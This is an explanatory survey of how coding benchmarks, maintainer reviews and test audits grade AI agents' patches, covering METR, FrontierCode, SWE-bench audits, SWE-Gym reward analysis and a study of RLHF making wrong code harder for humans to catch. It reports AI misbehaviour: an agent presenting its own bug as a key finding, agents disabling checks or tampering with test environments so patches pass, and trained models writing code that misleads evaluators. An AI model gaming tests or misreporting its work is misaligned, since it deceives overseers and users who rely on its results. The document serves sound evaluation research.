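METR estimated that, across successive models, adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. If that estimate were reliable, test scores would increasingly overstate progress. METR calls the evidence weak, and the breakdown supports that caution. Standard errors are in brackets, and a positive number in the last column means that test scores rose faster.

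| Patches included | Average gap, in points | Difference in yearly improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but the trend depends on which models and projects are included. Excluding GPT-5 cuts the trend by more than half, and in scikit-learn the trend reverses. The pytest gap is more than twice the scikit-learn gap, but one person reviewed all the pytest patches, so these figures can't separate the effect of a demanding project from that of a strict reviewer.

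### What the METR results apply to

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback. Human contributors usually revise their patches after review comments, and many gold patches had probably been revised this way before they were merged. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and project conventions. In practice, the time an agent and a maintainer need to finish a patch together may matter more than whether the first version is acceptable, but METR did not measure that time.

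The study covered part of one benchmark and used one set of software for running the agents. The issues were old, and the maintainers worked without continuous integration. Maintainers' standards may shift as they review more AI-written code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several generations of stronger models have followed it, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

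The gold patches in the sample were also small, changing about 17 lines on average. A smaller METR comparison in August 2025 covered one model and 18 tasks, for which the human changes averaged more than 500 lines. METR's own staff reviewed that code, knowing that an AI had written it. The March 2026 study improved on this by using maintainers, hiding authorship and measuring how often reviewers reject human patches. METR does not treat the two sets of results as comparable, because the earlier tasks were much harder. A 500-line change leaves far more room for choices about design, duplication and naming than a 17-line fix, so the March 2026 figures are weak evidence of how large agent patches would fare.

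### FrontierCode: turning a maintainer's judgement into a rubric

Asking maintainers to read every patch is slow, and they do not always agree with one another. For a benchmark called FrontierCode, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down in advance what they would require before merging. An automated grader applies those criteria to each new patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task.

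The grader combines several methods:

| What it grades | How |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs hidden tests on the patch |
| Build, style and existing features | Runs the project's own commands, which must succeed |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Limits which files and how many lines the patch may change |
| Code quality | Has a language model score the patch against written instructions |

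Requiring the agent's tests to fail on the original code rules out tests that pass both before and after the fix and so don't detect the bug. For tasks with many valid solutions, a language model can edit the hidden tests to match the names and wording the agent chose, so that a good patch doesn't fail because of those choices. The scores therefore depend partly on how well language models imitate reviewers.

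Maintainers mark each criterion either as a blocker, meaning they wouldn't merge a patch that failed it, or as a lesser mark of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. A patch that meets every blocker can still lose marks for readability, so a model's average score is usually lower than the share of its patches that meet every blocker, and never higher.

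In one task, the agent has to send all warnings in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the standard error stream. The printed output is correct, so a test that compares output would pass. But if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages, these warnings would be split between two places. The maintainer made this a blocker. Another maintainer might have merged the patch and asked for a tidier version later. A written rubric settles such questions, but it doesn't remove the subjectivity that METR found.

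To check the grading, Lu and colleagues had each task's author try to earn a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, to expose false positives, and then write a valid solution unlike the reference one, to expose false negatives. Devin also searched for ways to cheat. The author then wrote four solutions of varying quality to see whether their scores spread out as intended. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task, and researchers solved a random selection themselves to check that the instructions were clear and the grading fair.

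Based on an analysis of agents' attempts, Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassifications than on other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in the same post they describe the 81% as a reduction in false positives compared with SWE-Bench Pro. They do not report a blind trial like METR's, in which maintainers judge new agent patches and researchers compare their verdicts with the grader's. The checks make crude errors less likely, but they do not show how often a maintainer would agree with the grader about a patch that neither the author nor Cognition had anticipated. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models do not train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page in its benchmark catalogue, has the label "Not enough info".

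### FrontierCode 2.0 and current scores

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, keeps this method and raises the standard. Its tasks come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more blockers. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if an issue reports a bug that also exists in neighbouring code, the agent should fix it in both places.

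In its audits, Cognition also found subtle faults in code that projects had already merged, including a security vulnerability that it reported to the maintainers. The reference solution now differs from the original pull request in 80% of the tasks. This is another reason to doubt that every gold patch in METR's baseline deserved merging.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
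| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

In November, Anthropic reported that its newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0. Even the best models therefore earn less than half the available marks, although they are far more capable than the ones METR studied.

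Cognition's benchmark includes its own model, SWE-2, which it trained from Kimi K3. But SWE-2 fell from third of these eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0. The drop also shows how much a ranking can depend on the graders' criteria. SWE-2 and Claude Opus 5.5, for example, were within seven points of each other on the old version and are now more than 20 points apart. Because the tasks changed along with the criteria, we can't tell from the scores how much of the change came from stricter reviewing and how much from harder tasks.

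Comparisons with benchmarks that rely on tests have the same problem. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the model's 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 is well below its 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but above its 27.3% on the harder Terminal-Bench 4. METR avoids this problem by having maintainers review the same patches that were tested.

### Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks

Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with human judgement on a wider range of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

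Only some of this work involves code. In the project's first round, in October, Epoch used 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt without human help.

A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the criteria on a rubric. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this is still a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes. The models tended to meet the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models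 it was testing. A check that the experiment ran and produced a report would have missed this mistake, but a colleague reading the report could catch it.

The index and Epoch's tasks cover different work, so the 17-point difference doesn't directly measure what automated grading misses. A tie on a combined index can also hide differences between fields. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Part of the later gap between their successors may likewise come from the choice of tasks rather than the human grading.

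## Audits of the tests themselves

METR assumed that maintainers would reject almost every patch that failed the tests. This assumption is reasonable only if the tests rarely fail a correct patch. Several teams audited the tests in 2025 and 2026, looking for correct patches that failed and wrong patches that passed, and found more of both than earlier estimates had suggested.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

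OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI later estimated that 5% to 10% of those 500 tasks were flawed. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were limiting further gains.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow, enforcing details of one implementation. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking behaviour that the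 issue never mentioned. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

One of the wide tests comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The original pull request fixed three bugs in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's issue describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed the task.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. This share is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, and it is well above Epoch AI's range.

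A model may also pass a task's tests because it saw the fix during training, rather than because it can work one out. In one task from the web framework Django, the over-strict tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could also reproduce the gold patch or exact wording from the issue for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

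### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which usually need larger code changes than SWE-bench Verified tasks do. People wrote requirements for each task to supplement the original issue. The pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited this benchmark too.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports two reviews of 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as possibly broken. In one review, AI agents inspected each task's repository, ran its tests and examined failed attempts, and a researcher then made the final decision. In the other, five engineers examined each task, forming their own view from the instructions, the tests and the gold patch before they looked at the filter's analysis.

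The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. The engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, which are counted as sound in both percentages.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. Overly strict tests, instructions that leave out a requirement, and misleading instructions tend to make correct patches fail, while tests with low coverage let incomplete patches pass. The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. One possible reason is that the automated pipeline relied partly on records of failed attempts, which can expose tests that reject good patches but not tests that are missing.

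OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

In October 2026, Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, released a corrected version with Reflection AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and discarding 89, which left 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the faults that two AI-assisted audits had flagged.

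| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment can decide the result | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks are two thirds of the benchmark, about twice OpenAI's estimate. Much of the difference comes from the first row, which includes technical changes such as running only the relevant tests instead of the whole test suite. Without the first and last rows, the total is 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's figure, although the two teams didn't count exactly the same faults.

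If the hidden tests checked something the instructions didn't state, Dan and colleagues' engineers added the requirement to the instructions rather than loosening the tests. They did not explain how the gold patch met the requirement. If the tests were at fault, they normally discarded the task. After a repair, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, wrote a solution from the revised instructions. The team kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

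Failures that looked like limits of the models were often caused by faults in the tasks. In one task, agents had to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, they used its folder name, "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No AI system solved the task in the earlier runs, but all five systems tried on it succeeded once the instructions said to drop the ".app" ending. Before the repairs, no system had solved 18 of the 27 tasks whose instructions were repaired. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18.

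On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of tasks, and the weakest of the eleven systems tested passes 87.2%. Some of the passing patches may still be wrong. The engineers discarded tasks whose tests they knew to be weak, but they wrote almost no new tests, so any gaps they missed remain. They also tightened the grading to stop agents from looking up fixes online or tampering with the test environment.

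### Wrong patches that pass

Identifying a false positive requires evidence that a passing patch is wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches that three coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all of the developers' existing test files for each project, 7.8% of the patches failed.

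To find further errors, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the gold patch, or the reverse. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference does not prove that the agent's patch is wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, because the right behaviour was not specified in the issue or the repository.

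One wrong patch was meant to stop SymPy from reporting imaginary coordinates where there were none. The agent switched off the check in the mode where this happened, so SymPy also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. In one of the undecidable cases, an agent fixed an error that occurred when the plotting library Matplotlib saved a figure. After reloading, the figure no longer had its canvas, the object it is drawn on. The gold patch kept the canvas available, but the issue did not specify whether a fix had to do so.

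Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the passing patches are wrong, counting only definite errors. If every undecidable patch were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%. Much of the uncertainty comes from vague requirements, which more testing cannot resolve.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A language model first wrote tests for code near the gold patch that the existing tests did not run. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, putting it in fifth place.

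For example, one Django task was to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password. When the new tests used other types, such as a number, 25 patches failed because they did not convert the password to text.

Stronger tests can introduce new errors. When Yu and colleagues inspected their tests by hand, they found the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks enforced details specific to the gold patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the original total.

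An earlier project, UTBoost, also used a language model to add tests, but its tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, less than 1%. *SWE-Proof* reached 26.8% by counting any testable difference from the gold patch as an error. Estimates of how common false positives are therefore depend heavily on how thoroughly researchers test the patches and what they count as an error.

Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro. Agents' scores fell by 16.5 percentage points on average, slightly more than the 14.6-point drop on SWE-bench Verified.

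### Security holes that tests miss

Ordinary tests check that a program does what it should with normal input, but an attacker looks for unusual input that makes it do something else. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in seven agent systems, all running the older model GPT-4o-mini. The agents attempted 150 security-related programming tasks and produced 1,030 usable results.

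The researchers scanned the patches that passed the available functional checks, looking for dangerous code such as commands built from a user's input. The scans flagged 252 patches, and manual review confirmed security flaws in 170. In 82 of these, the agent had left out a necessary protection. In 36, it had added one that was incomplete or easy to bypass. In the remaining 52, it had introduced a new vulnerability.

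One task was to repair a program that ran system commands containing text from the user, which let an attacker add their own commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless text, so the patch passed.

Some of the systems had a language model review the code before finishing, but it missed many vulnerabilities. In one case, the reviewer checked that a file-reading feature was complete and approved it, although users could request files outside the permitted folder. The study covered only vulnerabilities that remained at the end, so it doesn't show how many others the reviewers caught.

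The 170 flaws are about 17% of the usable results, but this isn't an estimate of how often coding agents write insecure code, because Bai and colleagues chose security-related tasks and then looked for more examples of the patterns they were finding. Newer models may also do better. The study shows how a patch can pass its tests without fixing the intended vulnerability.

### The SWE-Gym audit

The benchmarks above measure finished models, whereas SWE-Gym is a widely used collection of GitHub tasks for training models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited it in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (November 2026). People who assemble such collections usually select tasks using the same before-and-after check as SWE-bench. The check shows that a model can earn the reward, but not that every correct patch would earn it.

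Zhang and colleagues used two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to examine each assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. An assertion is a single check within a test, such as whether an error message has a certain wording. If either model flagged an assertion as possibly rejecting a correct patch, each model wrote a "witness" patch that followed the issue but differed from the gold patch in the suspect detail. The models then ran the tests on the witnesses. A task counted as having a false negative only if its tests rejected a witness that the model that wrote it judged to be a reasonable solution. When the models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's witnesses and debated the case.

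Of the 2,001 tasks judged in this way, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable patch. Both models supported the verdict in 963 of these cases. About half involved behaviour not requested in the issue. Unspecified interfaces, exact wording and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

To find false positives, the researchers collected patches that a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had written and that passed the tests. A patch counted as a false positive if it met two conditions. Both auditing models had to judge it wrong without seeing the tests or the gold patch, and they had to supply a short script that gave the same result on the original code and the gold patch but a different one on the suspect patch. Such a script would show that the patch broke something that worked before. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches, 484 (26.1%) met both conditions.

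This method misses patches that fix only part of the problem without breaking anything else. The audit also left 37.3% of the passing patches undetermined, including 172 that both models judged wrong but had no working counterexample for, so in that respect 26.1% is a minimum.

Running the code proves that a test rejects a witness or that a patch changes some behaviour, but deciding whether the witness is reasonable or the change is wrong still takes judgement. Two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the models' verdicts. They agreed that the issue and the repository left the tested detail open for 33 of 45 suspect assertions. Of 15 patches the audit had labelled false positives, one researcher judged 10 wrong and the other 12. If those rates held for all 484 such patches, the confirmed share would be 17% to 21% rather than 26%. The sample is small, but it suggests that some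 of the audit's verdicts are too harsh.

The researchers repaired 184 tasks, nearly always by adding the missing requirement to the instructions, and removed the other tasks with false negatives. They released the remaining 1,087 tasks as SWE-Gym-Verified. In one task, the tests required an exact error message that the issue did not give. Qwen had failed all eight attempts, but after the researchers added the message to the instructions, it passed seven of eight.

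### Why METR found so few wrongly rejected patches

METR's maintainers approved a failing patch for only 1 of 27 issues, but this result and the 55% that Zhang and colleagues reported for SWE-Gym measure different things. METR looked at patches that agents had written, while Zhang and colleagues asked whether any reasonable patch would fail, even if no agent had written one before the audit.

A patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues took 29 tasks in which they could switch off every unfair assertion, and reran 864 failed attempts with those assertions off. Only 31% of the attempts then passed.

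The choice of tasks also matters, because METR used SWE-bench Verified, from which engineers had already removed many tasks with over-strict tests, while SWE-Gym had not gone through the same screening. METR's maintainers could also reject a working patch for poor style, so their approvals may understate how often the tests reject working code.

The two results are compatible because many tasks in a collection can have an unfair test even if most failed patches are wrong. METR's small sample gives little reason to think that counting failed patches as rejections changed its main result much, but it does not show that tests taken from pull requests are generally fair.

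### What unfair tests reward

One SWE-Gym training task, pandas-53409, has an unfair test. The issue proposed that pandas, a data library, phase out passing JSON text directly to its `read_json` function. An agent had to make the function display a warning. The hidden test required the exact sentence from the original pull request, but the issue did not give that wording.

In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and earned a reward of 1. The other six earned 0, and four of those failed only the test that checked the wording. Under standard GRPO, the calculation is

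mean = 2/8 = 0.25

standard deviation = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433

advantage of a passing attempt = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

advantage of a failing attempt = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training therefore favours the two patches with the wording the test expected. It equally discourages the four that failed only on wording and the two that also failed other tests. Zhang and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in their run would be +0.75 and −0.25, which would still favour the same two patches.

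In another task, the issue was a request to split long lists of accounts into pages. One hidden test also required this for a second kind of list that the issue didn't mention. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 fulfilled the request but earned no reward. The only attempt that earned a reward had also changed the second list, so the reward favoured doing more than the user had asked for.

Zhang and colleagues found that many tasks a model never solves are unfair, although developers often remove them on the assumption that they are too hard. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those that Qwen failed in all eight attempts had a false negative that the researchers could not or did not repair. The share was 20% among tasks that it solved in some attempts but not all.

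Removing the unsolved tasks does little to correct the training, however, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The harm comes from unfair tasks that only some attempts pass, because the model learns from the difference in rewards. These tasks made up 19.5% of the groups with mixed rewards when the model trained on the original tasks, and 19.9% after the researchers replaced the never-solved ones.

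### Training on audited tasks

To measure the effect of the errors, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks:

- a sample of the original tasks;
- the same sample with the never-solved tasks replaced by ones that the model sometimes solved;
- audited tasks, matched to the original sample in difficulty;
- the same audited tasks with extra tests to catch false positives.

They trained three models on each set, with different random seeds, and tested each on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from SWE-Bench Pro V2. None of these tasks came from repositories used in training.

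| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified, % passed | SWE-Bench Pro V2, % passed | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 | – |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 | +1.4 |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 | +3.9 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 | +4.5 |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than those trained on the original tasks, and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. On each benchmark alone, individual runs from the two groups overlapped. But on the average of the two benchmarks, every model trained on audited tasks gained more than every model trained on the original ones.

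Replacing the never-solved tasks helped less than auditing. The average gain was 0.9 points, or 2.3 points without one poor run, compared with 3.9 points for the audited tasks. Replacement may be better than training on the original tasks, but the experiment gives no evidence that it can substitute for an audit.

The benefit of the audit appeared late in training. On a separate set of 100 tasks used to monitor training, the groups scored similarly for the first 40 of 80 steps. The models trained on the original tasks peaked at step 30, with an average score of 52.5%, and fell to 48.0% by the end. Those trained on the audited tasks finished at 53.0%. The main results understate this difference because the researchers tested each model at its best point during training rather than at the end.

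The experiment does not identify the cause of the gain. The audited set has fewer misleading rewards, but its hardest tasks are also more useful because the model can earn a reward on them. The sets share only 314 of their 512 tasks, and only 42 of the audited tasks have repaired instructions. The result is therefore better evidence about replacing bad tasks than about repairing them.

Models can also learn a lot from imperfect tests without such an audit. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks with their original issues and tests. This gain is not directly comparable with those in the table, because the task collection and training method were different.

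### Whether false positives matter more

Compared with the audited tasks alone, the extra tests changed the average score by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, well within the variation between runs. This lack of a detectable effect seems to conflict with the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which false positives did more lasting damage than false negatives.

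The benchmark scores cannot show whether the extra tests taught a model to write fewer wrong patches that pass, because the benchmarks' own tests accept such patches. Suppose two models each pass 60 of 100 tasks, but 12 of the first model's passing patches are wrong and only 6 of the second's are. Both score 60%, although the first solved 48 tasks correctly and the second solved 54.

The two corrections also differed in strength. The audit removed or repaired every task with a confirmed false negative. The extra tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of patches from training. With three runs per set, the experiment could also miss a small effect.

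Zhang and colleagues also made a more direct comparison. On the 143 tasks with extra tests, they measured how often models trained with and without those tests passed them. In the two pairs of runs, the models trained with the extra tests passed only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often. The extra tests rejected many wrong patches, but the models barely learned to avoid writing such patches, at least within 80 steps.

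The models trained without the extra tests also did not learn to exploit the gaps. The share of their passing patches on the 143 tasks that those tests would have rejected stayed at about 19% throughout training. As with the short Python exercises in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, most of the gaps were probably specific to one task, which would explain why the false positives neither spread nor ruined the training. The result does not rule out harm from gaps that can be exploited across many tasks.

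Some evidence also suggests that stronger tests can help. Zhang and colleagues report that the *Arctic-SWE* team saw higher scores on unseen tasks after strengthening the tests for 4,889 training tasks that it had found too loose. That comparison used single runs, so some of the gain could be due to chance, but it covered far more tasks than the 143 in SWE-Gym. A better experiment would grade the finished models' patches with strengthened tests like those of Yu and colleagues, which could reveal an improvement that the original tests miss.

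## Experiments on how well people judge code

METR could not measure how often maintainers accept bad patches. Experimenters can measure this kind of error by independently establishing whether code is correct before asking people to judge it. The experiments described here mostly used students and small samples, so their error rates may not apply to maintainers. But the experiments do show which features of the code and circumstances of the review lead people to misjudge it.

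### Ten minutes per program

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for output that people approve of. Developers usually train a reward model to predict that approval, because collecting a human judgment of every output would cost too much. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether such training can make a model's mistakes harder for people to spot, even if nobody intends it to.

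Their programming experiment used APPS, a collection of contest-style problems with an average of 34 tests each. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate reference solutions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

Wen and colleagues hired 20 people and dropped those who cheated or worked carelessly in a trial round. The ten who remained were students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python, and some had also done competitive programming. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test inputs they wrote. A fully confident verdict earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. For each of 250 problems, evaluators judged one program the model wrote before the reinforcement learning and one it wrote after. No evaluator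 saw the same problem twice or knew which version of the model had written a program.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Share of all verdicts that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time spent on a program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Evaluators approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The first row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of problems does not explain the rise of 18.3 points. There were only about 100 such problems, so by a rough calculation the true rise could be anywhere from 5 to 32 points. Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, which is barely statistically significant at the usual threshold.

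The trained model's programs were harder to check. Evaluators spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain why they made more mistakes. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that evaluators tried. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators had trouble following the logic and relied more on running the code. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

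In one problem, a program must decide whether rearranging a list of 1s and −1s can make a given stretch of it add up to zero. The earlier program did its checking in a short function called `check`, where an evaluator could see that it used only the two ends of the stretch. The later program used nested loops and no helper functions. It passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one, but it passed every test that the evaluator wrote.

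### What the reward was

Although the study's title mentions human feedback, Wen and colleagues used automated tests to set the reward in the programming experiment because they didn't have enough human verdicts on code to train a reward model. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts matched those of evaluators (correlation of 0.59) almost as closely as evaluators matched one another (0.63).

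In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the study's training code probably inflated its results. They focused on the study's other experiment, in which a model answered questions about long stories and the evaluators' false-positive rate rose by about 24 points. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The training code also shortened the stories so much that the model being trained could not have determined the answer in about 88% of cases.

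Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one version of the question-answering task, using the full stories, a newer model and different prompts. Accuracy rose above 70%, whereas in the original run it had fallen while the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was little better than guessing, but the original pattern did not return. The original result therefore depended on the choice of model or prompts as well as on the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluations.

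Chandna and colleagues inspected the setup for the programming task but did not rerun the training. The training code had cut short about 35% of the prompts, so the model sometimes had to write a program without seeing all the requirements. It also limited each program to 384 tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word), which may have led the model to write dense code that people find hard to read. Even so, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on code.

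In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they made the rewards flawed on purpose, to imitate supervisors with little time or information. They never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, so they still call the deception unintended, while accepting that others might define the term differently. They also point out that several popular training programs shorten long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on full-length inputs.

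The critique does not undermine the human results for code, in which ten evaluators accepted more of the model's wrong programs after training than before it. A simpler explanation than the model learning to mislead people may be that training removed the mistakes that are easy to catch. Suppose evaluators accept 10% of the wrong programs that fail an easy test and 60% of those that pass all the easy tests. If training raises the share of wrong programs that pass the easy tests from 40% to 75%, the false-positive rate rises from 30% to 47.5%. That is almost the change Wen and colleagues measured, even though these hypothetical evaluators are no worse than before at judging either kind of program.

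Another run fits this explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for passing all the tests, its programs were correct more often and the evaluators' false-positive rate rose much less. They do not say whether this run had the same length limits. If it did, the limits alone cannot explain the main result.

The programming experiment is therefore better evidence about combining two judges than about training on human approval. A reviewer who tries two or three simple inputs repeats a check that a model trained on tests has already learned to pass. Approval from such a reviewer adds little information beyond the test results, even if the reviewer is honest, motivated and independent.

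The 48% false-positive rate probably does not apply to maintainers. If maintainers accepted 48% of bad patches and a larger share of good ones, they would accept at least 48% overall, but METR's maintainers accepted only about 39% of the agent patches that had passed the tests. Maintainers know their project and can reject a patch just because it is hard to follow, whereas these evaluators judged only whether an unfamiliar program was correct.

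### Recognising wrong security patches

Contest problems have many official tests that can settle whether a program is correct. Security patches are harder to judge, because a patch can pass the available tests without fixing the vulnerability. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, tested whether people can recognise such patches. They published their design and hypotheses in 2022, before running the experiment.

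The participants were 72 master's students in computer science at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. They first had about 90 minutes of training in finding vulnerabilities, which more than half had never done before. They then reviewed 34 patches for seven real vulnerabilities in Java projects. Automatic repair tools from before the era of language models had written the patches, and the students knew that every patch had passed the tests.

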